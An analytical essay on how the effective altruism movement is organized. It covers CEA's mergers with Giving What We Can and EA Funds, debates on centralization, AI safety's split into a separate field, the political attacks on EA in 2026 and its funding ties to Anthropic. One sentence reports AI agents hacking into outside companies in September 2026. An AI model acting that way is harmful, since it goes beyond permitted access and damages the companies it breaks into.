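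The merger was bad for Giving What We Can. MacAskill's plan for the new organization had already called for less focus on donating as a way to do good. From 2017 to 2019 CEA invested little in Giving What We Can, wrote to its members less often and let its website lose some features, although people continued to take the pledge. CEA's executive director later said that the main reason to undo the merger was that it hadn't worked as well as CEA had hoped. An independent charity devoted to the pledge would have been less likely to lose interest in it.

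In its plans for 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) proposed to narrow its scope and consider spinning off Giving What We Can and EA Funds. It hired a new head for each that July, and by December both heads reported to the board instead of to CEA's executive director. The two projects stayed in the same legal entity, and CEA still handled their operations. CEA hoped they would grow faster on their own while it concentrated on the community's discussion spaces. By then it counted running too many unrelated projects and neglecting Giving What We Can among its past mistakes.

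Giving What We Can gained 623 new pledges between January and October 2020, 77 percent more than in the same months of 2019. Donations to the four main funds in EA Funds rose by 45 percent to $6.5 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the two services' new heads much of the credit, but thought that the movement's general growth and promotion by the podcaster Sam Harris had also helped.

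The timing makes it hard to credit the separation itself. New pledges tripled in the first three months after Giving What We Can's new head arrived, when CEA's executive director was still in charge. EA Funds did not leave CEA's management until December. Before the separation, each service had gained somebody whose only job was to run it. Funding then increased, at least for Giving What We Can, whose budget rose from $61,000 in 2020 to $246,000 in 2021.

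*CEA's 2020 annual review* says that CEA improved its programs while narrowing its scope, though its executive director had hoped for more progress on local groups.

EA Funds still depended on others for money as well as operations. In 2023 it was trying to reduce its reliance on Open Philanthropy, which agreed to match donations to two of the funds two to one, up to $3.5 million each. Without new donations, the two funds expected to have about $1.1 million between them for the next six months, and they wanted to raise another $7.4 million.

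EA Funds had operated independently since 2020 without needing its own finance and legal teams, but this ended when Effective Ventures decided to wind down. EA Funds made complex grants in several countries and handled more than $10 million a year with only two full-time employees. It had to build those teams or join an organization that had them. calebp and colleagues chose CEA because they thought this gave EA Funds its best chance of surviving, and because CEA wanted to raise money and make grants as part of its stewardship. Giving What We Can was another possible home, since it already took donations for the funds. In 2020, a Forum user had suggested that EA Funds and Giving What We Can leave CEA together.

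CEA's departure from Effective Ventures was delayed, so the merger took effect inside Effective Ventures on 1 July 2025. It involved a planned two-month pause in processing new grants, so anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least August.

The Animal Welfare Fund raised almost as much in 2025 as in the previous three years combined, but the merger only happened halfway through that year. The other three funds did little, and Zach and Oscar describe them as in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire people to lead them. The Animal Welfare Fund was the only one with a full-time chair. In both 2020 and 2025, services did well once one capable person worked on them full time, whether the services were leaving CEA or joining it. These are only a handful of cases, but I think having such a person explains the results better than whether the service was part of CEA.

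### The case for more mergers

In the same month that MacAskill raised the idea of dissolving CEA, Ozzie Gooen (2023) argued in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* that the movement already had too many organizations. Gooen, who ran QURI, a research group with two staff, thought it unusual for so few funders to support so many tiny charities. He argued that when charities all get their money from the same place, they have most of the disadvantages of being small and few of the advantages.

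A large organization can move people to where it needs them. Gooen says Amazon built the first version of Prime in under two months largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly assign the right people to it. A charity employee who wants to work on another charity's project, even for a few months, usually has to resign and apply for a new job, which can take half a year. Small charities are also hard to close. A large organization can end a project and give its best people other work, but a charity with a single mission tends to try one funder after another and may continue for months with a few staff and too little money.

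Some people took the FTX crisis as proof that Effective Ventures had grown too big. Gooen guessed that it had about 100 employees, compared with roughly 1,600 at the Gates Foundation and 1,155 at the American Civil Liberties Union. This comparison is a good response to concerns about headcount, but the crisis affected every project at Effective Ventures, even those with no connection to FTX of their own.

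His evidence that big companies use talent better than startups is weak. He compares Apple, whose value rose from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion after 2005, with all the startups that have gone through Y Combinator, which were worth a combined $600 billion. But Apple did far better than almost every other company that was already large in 2005, so he is comparing one exceptional company with a whole group of startups.

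People with their own small organizations replied to Gooen. One said that founders work much harder because the organization feels like theirs. Another agreed with Gooen and said that small charities on short grants struggle to offer parental leave, job security or promotion, so they lose good candidates who can't take the risk.

Growth can also make an organization more cautious. In another Forum discussion about centralization, a former Rethink Priorities researcher recalled feeling less free to publish controversial ideas as the organization grew. For example, publicly doubting the promise of work on wild animals might have made it harder for colleagues to raise money for that work.

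Mergers also make it harder for donors to show which services they value. Suppose a donor chooses between two organizations that each run six programs. If the gift shows only that the donor prefers at least one program at the chosen organization to at least one at the other, it rules out only one in 924 possible rankings of the twelve programs. If each organization ran a single program, the gift would show which of the two the donor preferred. Donors can restrict their gifts or explain what they like, but an organization with many programs can still keep a weak one going for years on money that donors meant for the others.

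Gooen's argument counts against dividing CEA into many small organizations. At the end of 2025, 16 of CEA's 66 staff worked in operations. If the other 50 formed six equal organizations, each would have about eight people, and Gooen calls an organization with fewer than 20 tiny. The six would have to share an operations team or each build their own.

Gooen also doesn't want everything in one organization. He thinks it makes sense to set up a new nonprofit for a project if the project would be a serious legal or reputational liability to a host organization, or if a large part of its work is evaluating senior people or other organizations. The second condition closely fits grantmaking and also fits the community health team.

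### Which functions could stand alone

CEA's functions differ so much that a single answer is unlikely to be right for all of them. The table gives my rough assessment of six functions.

| Function | Does one provider serve everyone better? | Conflict of interest with CEA's other work | Cost of separation | Existing alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Mostly, since writers go where the readers are | Serious: CEA moderates criticism of itself | Moderate: the same team builds CEA's other websites | LessWrong and Reddit, for part of the audience |
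| Conferences | Yes for one big gathering, no for regional events | Moderate: CEA controls access to useful contacts | Moderate: contracts and finance | Local organizers, many with CEA's support |
| Group support | Within one university, usually | Serious if CEA's money discourages groups from criticizing it | Moderate: risk of duplicated help | Global Challenges Project, national associations |
| Courses | No | Slight | Low | Courses that local groups teach |
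| Grantmaking | No, because applicants benefit from a second opinion | Severe: some applicants compete with CEA | High: law, tax and compliance | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund |
| Communications | Partly | Serious: CEA's interests and the movement's can differ | High: skilled staff are scarce | Other organizations' own press work |

Grantmaking has the strongest case for independence. calebp and colleagues acknowledge that the merger could make it harder for projects that compete with CEA to get funding, and that grantmakers inside CEA may favor its interests in ways nobody can entirely correct. As safeguards, each fund can spend donations only on its own grants, EA Funds won't pay CEA's operating costs, and fund managers still recommend the grants. But CEA reviews their recommendations before it pays. The announcement describes this review as covering due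 diligence and legal compliance, but it is unclear whether the review is limited to those purposes.

The conflict of interest is mostly confined to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for work that builds the movement. Somebody who applies for money to start a better newsletter would be competing with CEA, unlike a shrimp charity applying to the Animal Welfare Fund. The Infrastructure Fund and CEA's groups team have both funded local groups, and at the time of the announcement CEA hadn't decided which should do so in future. CEA could remove much of the conflict by letting outsiders decide on applications that overlap with its own programs, which would cost far less than setting up four new grantmaking charities.

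Rival funders can also cause problems, because their decisions, too, affect the reputation of everyone in effective altruism. For example, Manifund hired Caroline Ellison despite what Jacobin called "considerable uproar". Still, applicants whom CEA turns down benefit from being able to apply to Manifund.

The Forum would lose much of its value if its readers scattered across several sites, so the realistic choice is who runs it. CEA benefits somewhat from having its web team in the same organization as its other programs. The team helped redesign the EA Funds website in 2025, and the share of visitors who left after one page fell from 46 to 38 percent, though Zach and Oscar had not yet seen a rise in the share who donate. Two organizations could have produced the same website under an agreement. Independent moderators would address the most serious conflict of interest, CEA's control over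 criticism of itself, without moving the site or splitting the team.

Organizations can cooperate well at conferences without shared management. Giving What We Can became its own legal entity in August 2024 and soon reported benefits from running its own operations (Giving What We Can, 2024). It kept signing people up at CEA's conferences, and CEA's events produced 151 full pledges and 205 trial pledges in 2025. Giving What We Can counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, and by that measure the total was 76 percent higher than in 2024.

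Local groups are harder to divide among organizations because few universities can support two. Different sponsors can still serve different universities, as the Global Challenges Project did when its founders thought CEA was neglecting some student groups. MacAskill thought they did a great job. Probably Good, the alternative to 80,000 Hours, had an easier task because people can take career advice from two organizations and lose only time. 80,000 Hours itself encouraged the project. These are impressions from insiders who liked competition, and I know of no comparison of what the rivals' users went on to do.

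Courses need a central provider less than the rest of CEA's work does. About 770 people completed CEA's online courses in 2025, while roughly 935 completed introductory programs at university groups that CEA supports. CEA can offer a curriculum and train teachers while others do most of the teaching. A bad course would also do less damage than a bad conference because fewer people would depend on it.

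Communications looks like the worst function to separate from CEA in practice. CEA's communications team had three people at the end of 2025, and two teams competing for the same few candidates would probably both be too small. But keeping communications within CEA creates a conflict of interest. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Director of Marketing and Communications* (2026), a job advertisement from November offering $220,000 a year, lists both shaping public understanding of effective altruism and protecting CEA's reputation among the new director's duties. These goals are usually compatible, but they conflict when CEA itself has done something wrong, and the director will report to CEA's chief executive.

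CEA posted the advertisement three days after Digital Journal ran an AFP story that mentioned accusations that the movement was cult-like and alarmist. A press team has to answer such accusations quickly, and several independent teams might contradict each other. I would keep a single team for now, but have someone outside CEA speak for the movement whenever a story is about CEA.

### The decision to stay together

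In March 2025, Robinson and Howie decided against breaking up CEA and promised to "operate as one CEA." Staff would shift from seeking the best result for each program separately to seeking the best result for EA as a whole.

A conference team that wants the highest attendance might keep inviting people who would learn more from a cheaper online course, and a manager who oversees both programs can stop it. But Robinson and Howie spend much more of their argument on why the movement needs a steward than on why the steward should run all these services. A steward could instead set common goals and help other organizations meet them.

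The decision also went against the lesson CEA had drawn in 2020 about running too many projects. calebp and colleagues acknowledged that taking back EA Funds would make CEA somewhat less focused, while many of the same people were working on both the merger and the departure from Effective Ventures. They argued that CEA had more staff and better internal systems than when EA Funds left. This is plausible, but the three funds were still waiting for leaders, which suggests that CEA had less management capacity than it needed.

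### What the 2025 results can and cannot show

CEA's first year under this strategy went well by its own measures. Engagement rose by 20 to 25 percent, at least twice the target. Spending rose by only 0.4 percent once Zach and Oscar excluded EA Funds and an Oxford office building that CEA took over during the year. Spending per participant therefore fell by roughly 16 to 20 percent. CEA offset the cost of its larger staff by spending less on other things.

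Some of the growth was probably recovery. CEA had given growth a low priority in 2024, and engagement with most of its programs had fallen moderately for two years. A program that shrinks by 10 percent a year for two years needs to grow by 23 percent to recover. CEA was also hiring throughout 2025. Zach and Oscar set growth targets of 10 to 15 percent for 2026, below what CEA had just achieved, so that staff could spend more time preparing for faster growth later. One year is too short to judge whether the bigger organization is worth its cost.

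Even several years like 2025 could not show that one organization does better than separate ones would. Nobody ran the same services through separate organizations that year, so there is nothing to compare CEA with. Many of CEA's improvements also didn't depend on its size or range of services. It rewrote the welcome emails for newsletter subscribers, marketed EA Global harder and supported nine EA Summits instead of three. An independent newsletter or conference organization could have done the same.

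Results also varied inside CEA. The number of people who read at least 20 Forum posts and wrote something fell slightly, from 1,809 to 1,798, while attendance at the Summits more than doubled. The communications team ended the year with fewer than half the staff it had planned. If shared management were the main cause of success, the programs under it should have had more similar results.

Counting only CEA's own users can also show growth when the movement as a whole has shrunk. Suppose CEA serves 10,000 people and takes over a rival that serves 3,000 others. A third of the rival's users dislike the change and leave. CEA can then report 20 percent growth, to 12,000 people, although the movement has shrunk from 13,000 to 12,000. I have no evidence that this happened in 2025. CEA did take on the EA Opportunities Board, a listing of jobs and programs, but Zach and Oscar say the board would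 otherwise have ceased to exist. If so, the movement gained from CEA's help.

Running the programs together may still have helped in ways the totals don't show. For example, CEA encourages the student groups it advises to send committed members to its conferences. It would help to know how many first-time attendees came through another CEA program, and whether more did than in years when CEA's teams worked more separately. Even if many did, separate organizations might refer people to each other just as well, as CEA's conferences now do for Giving What We Can.

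CEA could get better evidence by letting someone else run part of a service. It might invite outside organizations to teach some of its online courses for two years, then compare their cost per graduate, and what their graduates did next, with those of the courses CEA taught over the same period. Courses are a good place to start because they are easy to hand over and take back. Robinson and Howie also planned to eventually extend their growth targets from CEA's programs to EA as a whole. Under those targets, CEA would get no credit for users it had merely taken from another organization.

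## How a movement centered on AI coordinates

If CEA sets growth targets for effective altruism as a whole, it will have to decide whether to count the growing number of people who work on AI safety (keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm) but have never thought of themselves as effective altruists. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, not because of EA. Olvera, who came to EA as a diplomat in 2017, thinks AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement.

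### What AI safety runs for itself

The field trains its own newcomers through programs such as BlueDot's courses and the MATS research fellowship. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wrote that MATS and similar fellowships were growing at a "prodigious pace". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.) On university campuses, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups. He thought posts got much better intellectual engagement on LessWrong than on the EA Forum. Some employers were offering new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares.

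AI safety also has its own conferences and think tanks, many of which get money from Coefficient Giving, CEA's largest funder. By Jacobin's count, nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety. About $150 million, less than a third as much, went to global health and development. Robinson told AFP that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Both claims can be true, because he was counting the whole movement over a long period, and many donors give to malaria charities without going through Coefficient Giving.

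AI safety has its own institutions but still shares its main funder with CEA. Its other links to CEA are mostly personal. MacAskill wrote his post as a memo for CEA's Coordination Forum. He quoted Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, who had listed prominent AI researchers who had posted or commented on the EA Forum. Some of them work at Anthropic or at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, pays for AI safety work. EA Global also introduces people from other fields to the subject. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that he had found EA's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thought he had been "totally wrong about it."

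If CEA closed, AI safety researchers would lose a grantmaker and a good place to meet people, but they could still train, publish and get paid. CEA would find it much harder to replace the money it gets from funders who care mainly about AI if they left.

MacAskill also reported the argument that the two movements should stay close because people with EA's habits of thought do more valuable AI safety work than others. He said many of his examples were too sensitive to publish. Parikh's list shows that many leading researchers have spent time around EA, but not that EA made them better at their jobs.

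### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours used to help people choose among all of EA's causes. In March 2025, days before it left Effective Ventures, it announced that it would put its active effort into AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, governments had not yet settled the rules for it, and the staff couldn't cover AI well while covering everything else.

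AI had topped 80,000 Hours' list of the world's problems since 2016, so the biggest change was to its other work. It planned "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI and less community building for EA, though its old articles stayed online and its job board still listed other work. It acknowledged that this would leave other causes more neglected. It pointed people to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers for those causes, and to CEA for community building.

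80,000 Hours originally wrote of "AGI by 2030". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it puts neither above 50 percent. This slightly weakens the case for hurrying, but a few extra years matter less to an organization that considers AGI the world's most important problem.

*80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by someone new to EA, said the pivot to AI might be justified but was wary of the "lack of transparency and input". A harsher critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the analysis finished, when comparing causes had always been the core of its work. Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that every organization has to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, including of a charity that hands out bednets, but many newcomers had relied on 80,000 Hours to help them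 compare those goals.

CEA had no power to stop the change, and 80,000 Hours probably knew its own strengths better than CEA did. A steward could still notice that students undecided between AI, farmed animals and global health have lost the best-known source of advice, and help Probably Good or someone else reach them.

### What is left for effective altruism

In AI safety circles, MacAskill often met people who saw EA as a legacy movement that could fade away. Others wanted it to go back to global health, animal welfare and giving. He would rather EA take on the problems of AGI that AI safety organizations mostly leave alone, such as the use of AI to seize political power, the moral status of AI systems and the governance of outer space. He suggested that at least 30 percent of what EA teaches should cover causes beyond AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health, and that about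 15 percent of its people should work on such causes for now, rising to 30 percent or more later.

A general movement could be useful because these areas have almost no fellowships or employers. They also can't absorb many people yet, so MacAskill expected most interested people to work on something else for a few years and switch later. Somebody would have to stay in touch with them in the meantime, and AI safety's existing training programs have little reason to do it.

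CEA has refused to become an AI organization. MacAskill agrees with putting "principles first," but he worries that people use the phrase to defend the "same old cause-areas we always had." He denies having switched from EA to AI, because he thinks EA's principles lead to a focus on AI when the world is changing this fast. Someone who joined EA to help chickens may find it hard to distinguish this from the movement switching to AI.

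MacAskill also thinks AI has weakened the case for growth. If AGI is near, new recruits have less time to become useful, and billions of dollars in new donations may arrive even if EA recruits no one. He would therefore focus more on improving EA's culture than on enlarging the movement, and let an organization such as Giving What We Can concentrate on growth.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents hacked into outside companies, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. President Trump called the danger a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an account belonging to the Pentagon's research and engineering office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, who runs the office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian"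 ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said EA-linked organizations were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had drawn new attention to AI regulation. Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

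The following week, a memo about EA circulated in the White House. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), although AFP called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "shrimp over families". The memo listed Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built EA's network, and called the family's ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". It also mentioned abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried. The *New York Post* called EA a "wacky cult", and the *Daily Caller* called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

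Critics on the left attacked EA for being too close to the AI industry. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accused Silicon Valley's elite of embracing EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

Trump's allies had a point about the movement's influence. EA-linked funders have paid for AI safety research for years, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But the September calls for a slowdown also came from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Elon Musk, whom the administration could not easily dismiss as EA philanthropists. Nolan and Forlini (2026) wrote in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation were attacking EA to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to new laws.

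### Who answered

Individuals wrote most of the public replies. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist and political conservative in the movement, had been asking for help since at least March, when Sacks accused EA of secretly running an AI safety group called Humans First. In September, in the Forum thread *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, Miller complained of a "real leadership vacuum" and asked where CEA, 80,000 Hours, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving were. He called his attempts to correct the worst claims on X "a very lonely fight". CEA's media relations manager replied that her team was taking the situation seriously and invited him to email for details.

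Other readers thought silence was wiser. One argued that replying would give the attacks more weight than they deserved, and another expected Trump to move on within a week. A third suspected that some of EA's leaders welcomed the attacks, because opposition from Trump might attract young people on the left. Miller thought that would be a terrible strategy for a movement that had tried for fifteen years to stay nonpartisan. He wanted EA to approach open-minded conservative commentators and signed another member's "Declaration of Effective Americanism".

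The replies from prominent supporters were also inconsistent. Singer argued in October that EA had been right about AI for years, and contrasted its work with the administration's cuts to foreign aid and tax cuts for the wealthy. Olvera stressed that people who think AI will probably kill everyone are a "loud minority", even within AI safety. Miller's conservative commentators would probably have preferred Olvera's reply to Singer's.

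The economist Bryan Caplan praised EA's earlier charity work but argued that the harm from its efforts to hold back AI would probably outweigh all of that good. The philosopher Walter Veit replied the next day and invited him to debate (Veit, *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*, 2026). An official spokesperson would have struggled to answer Caplan without taking a position on how dangerous AI is.

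AFP's interviews with Robinson and Hoeijmakers appeared on 9 November, eight weeks after the Pentagon post. Neither tried to speak for the whole movement. Robinson said it would be false to say "EA is AI safety". Hoeijmakers, who approved of EA having no leader, said the movement had become large enough to influence the world, so people were noticing it.

Anthropic's leaders had distanced themselves from EA well before the attacks. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." This left EA's defenders to answer for the company's influence.

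CEA hired a head of communications in 2022 to work for effective altruism as a whole. A commenter on *EA in the mainstream media* noted that people were already worried about too much centralization. In Miller's thread, a reader from EA Netherlands estimated that CEA spent $0.8 to $0.9 million on communications and marketing in 2025, about 4 percent of its budget. The reader wanted CEA to spend 10 to 15 percent, taking most of the increase from its events budget. 80,000 Hours has spent $2 to $3 million a year on marketing since 2022. Another reader searched briefly and found that most AI safety organizations seemed to have nobody responsible for communicating with the general public.

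### What effect the attacks and replies had

The attacks did little to calm the public about AI. Nolan and Forlini cited a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The hacking incidents could easily explain that growth. EA's reputation may also have suffered even as more people came to share its worries, but the poll didn't measure views of EA.

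One commenter in Miller's thread used Wikipedia pageviews as a rough measure of interest in EA. By that measure, the September attacks drew less interest than OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in 2023, which many people blamed on EA, and much less than the collapse of FTX. Interest had already begun to fall. Miller doubted that people who were angry at EA on X would look it up on Wikipedia first. Pageviews also don't distinguish curiosity from hostility.

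Robinson pointed to attendance at the New York conference as a sign that EA was "on an up". People who travel to an EA conference are among the least likely to believe EA is a cult, so attendance is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. None of this evidence shows whether Singer, Miller or CEA changed anyone's mind.

### Whether AI makes a center more useful

Fast progress in AI gives a coordinating body more to do. MacAskill expects most people to change their plans too slowly as AI changes the world. If the most important problems look different every year, it helps to have someone bring together people from different causes, share new information and point out what everyone is neglecting. The memo also showed that critics of AI safety will attack shrimp welfare and foreign aid too, so the behavior of AI organizations can affect even an animal charity that has never discussed AI.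 The unilateralist's curse is a reason for AI organizations to consult others before taking a risky public step.

But a central body can also be slow. 80,000 Hours changed direction by persuading its own staff and board, whereas a movement-wide decision would have needed agreement from people who think AI matters much less. A few separate organizations trying different responses may adapt faster than one that needs everyone's agreement.

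Disagreement is the bigger problem. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that advanced AI would kill everyone, and MacAskill found its arguments disappointing. Some effective altruists work at AI companies to make them safer, while others think much of this safety research mainly makes AI more powerful. Suppose EA had official positions on working at AI companies, pausing AI development and regulation, and 60 percent of members agreed with each. If their views on the three questions were independent, only about 22 percent would agree with all of them. Real views are related, so the true figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 60 percent.

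Any spokesperson who answered those questions would commit global health and animal charities to one side of a fight over AI. Critics linked the charities to that side in 2026 without a spokesperson to quote, and an official position would give them better evidence. It would also make it harder for a malaria charity to truthfully tell a Republican donor that it has no view on AI regulation.

CEA can avoid most of this by correcting factual errors about EA and explaining how its members reason, while leaving AI safety organizations to argue for their own policies. When a reporter asks whether EA wants a pause, CEA could describe the main views and suggest someone who holds each. This answer would be less quotable but accurate. AI safety organizations would then need their own press staff, which they can afford.

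MacAskill would not expect even this to make EA popular. A year before the attacks, he wrote that a "PR mentality" had failed even as PR, because EA would be controversial whatever it did. He wanted effective altruists to ask what is true and important before asking what is good for the brand. The events of 2026 support his prediction about controversy. Communications work can still be useful, though, because correcting a false claim helps people understand what is true as well as helping the brand.

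### Ties to Anthropic

Robinson, CEA's chief executive, used to help oversee Anthropic, the AI company that critics most often link to EA. In September 2023 Anthropic named him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board. He was still a trustee when he took over CEA a few months later, but has since left the trust.

Robinson had a conflict of loyalties while he was both an Anthropic trustee and head of CEA, even though the trust was not meant to enrich him. Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, but the trust now elects a majority of the board, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). A trustee shares responsibility for how Anthropic is governed, while the head of CEA may need to defend effective altruists who think Anthropic shouldn't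 exist. The conflict is smaller now that he has left the trust, but reporters still call him about EA and AI. AFP quoted him in a story that discussed Anthropic's ties to EA without mentioning his past role. CEA should tell reporters about that role whenever the subject is Anthropic, because they will find out anyway.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, has closer ties to AI companies. Its former leader, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Many other people in AI safety have worked for, funded or advised one of the leading companies, so a rule that excluded everyone with such a tie would leave few experts. CEA could instead publish its leaders' ties to AI companies and let people without such ties decide questions that directly affect those companies.

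CEA has to answer one of those questions to compile its own statistics. It counts how many of its users hold jobs it considers high-impact, so it has to decide whether a job at Anthropic qualifies. Either answer takes a side in one of the movement's sharpest disagreements.

### Money from Anthropic

In 2025 MacAskill wrote that the rising value of AI companies would soon give hundreds of people very substantial amounts to donate, totaling billions of dollars. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and Jacobin valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, according to *Fortune*. The pledge doesn't require them to give to EA causes, and other employees can keep their money or support anything they like.

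Torres (2026), a longtime critic of EA, predicts in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the sale of Anthropic's shares will bring "billions and billions" to the movement, and finds this alarming. Torres also calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". That goes too far, because Anthropic's leaders have worked hard to distance themselves from EA, although *Time* found deep EA ties among its early staff and funders.

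Hundreds of new donors could weaken a single funder's control over EA. Suppose the largest funder provides $70 million of the $100 million that EA's movement-building projects receive, and Anthropic's staff add another $100 million a year from their shares. How much control the largest funder would lose depends on who decides where the new money goes.

| Situation | Share of the money that the largest funder directs | Fall in giving if Anthropic's shares lose half their value |
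|---|---|---|
| Before the new donors | 70% | None |
| New donors decide for themselves | 35% | 25% |
| New donors let the largest funder direct three-fifths of their gifts | 65% | 25% |

People with demanding jobs at an AI company may have little time to study charities, so many could follow the same adviser. The movement would then have many more donors but few additional decision-makers. Its income would also depend on one company's share price. Donors could remove most of this risk by selling their shares soon after they are allowed to and spreading their gifts over several years.

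Selling would do less to reduce the conflict of interest. An organization that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI would be asking for money from people whose careers and friends are at a company that builds it. Some would give anyway, since Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves and its chief executive supports slowing down. But a charity that isn't sure how its donors feel may soften its criticism without being asked, and neither the donors nor the public would see what it had left out.

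The new money could also pay for projects that Coefficient Giving has had little reason to fund, such as a rival to EA Global or outside investigators for complaints about CEA. A few donors each giving $500,000 a year could sustain an independent group even if CEA and Coefficient Giving disliked it. The best sign that Anthropic's wealth had spread power more widely would be regular grants from Anthropic staff to organizations that criticize the company.
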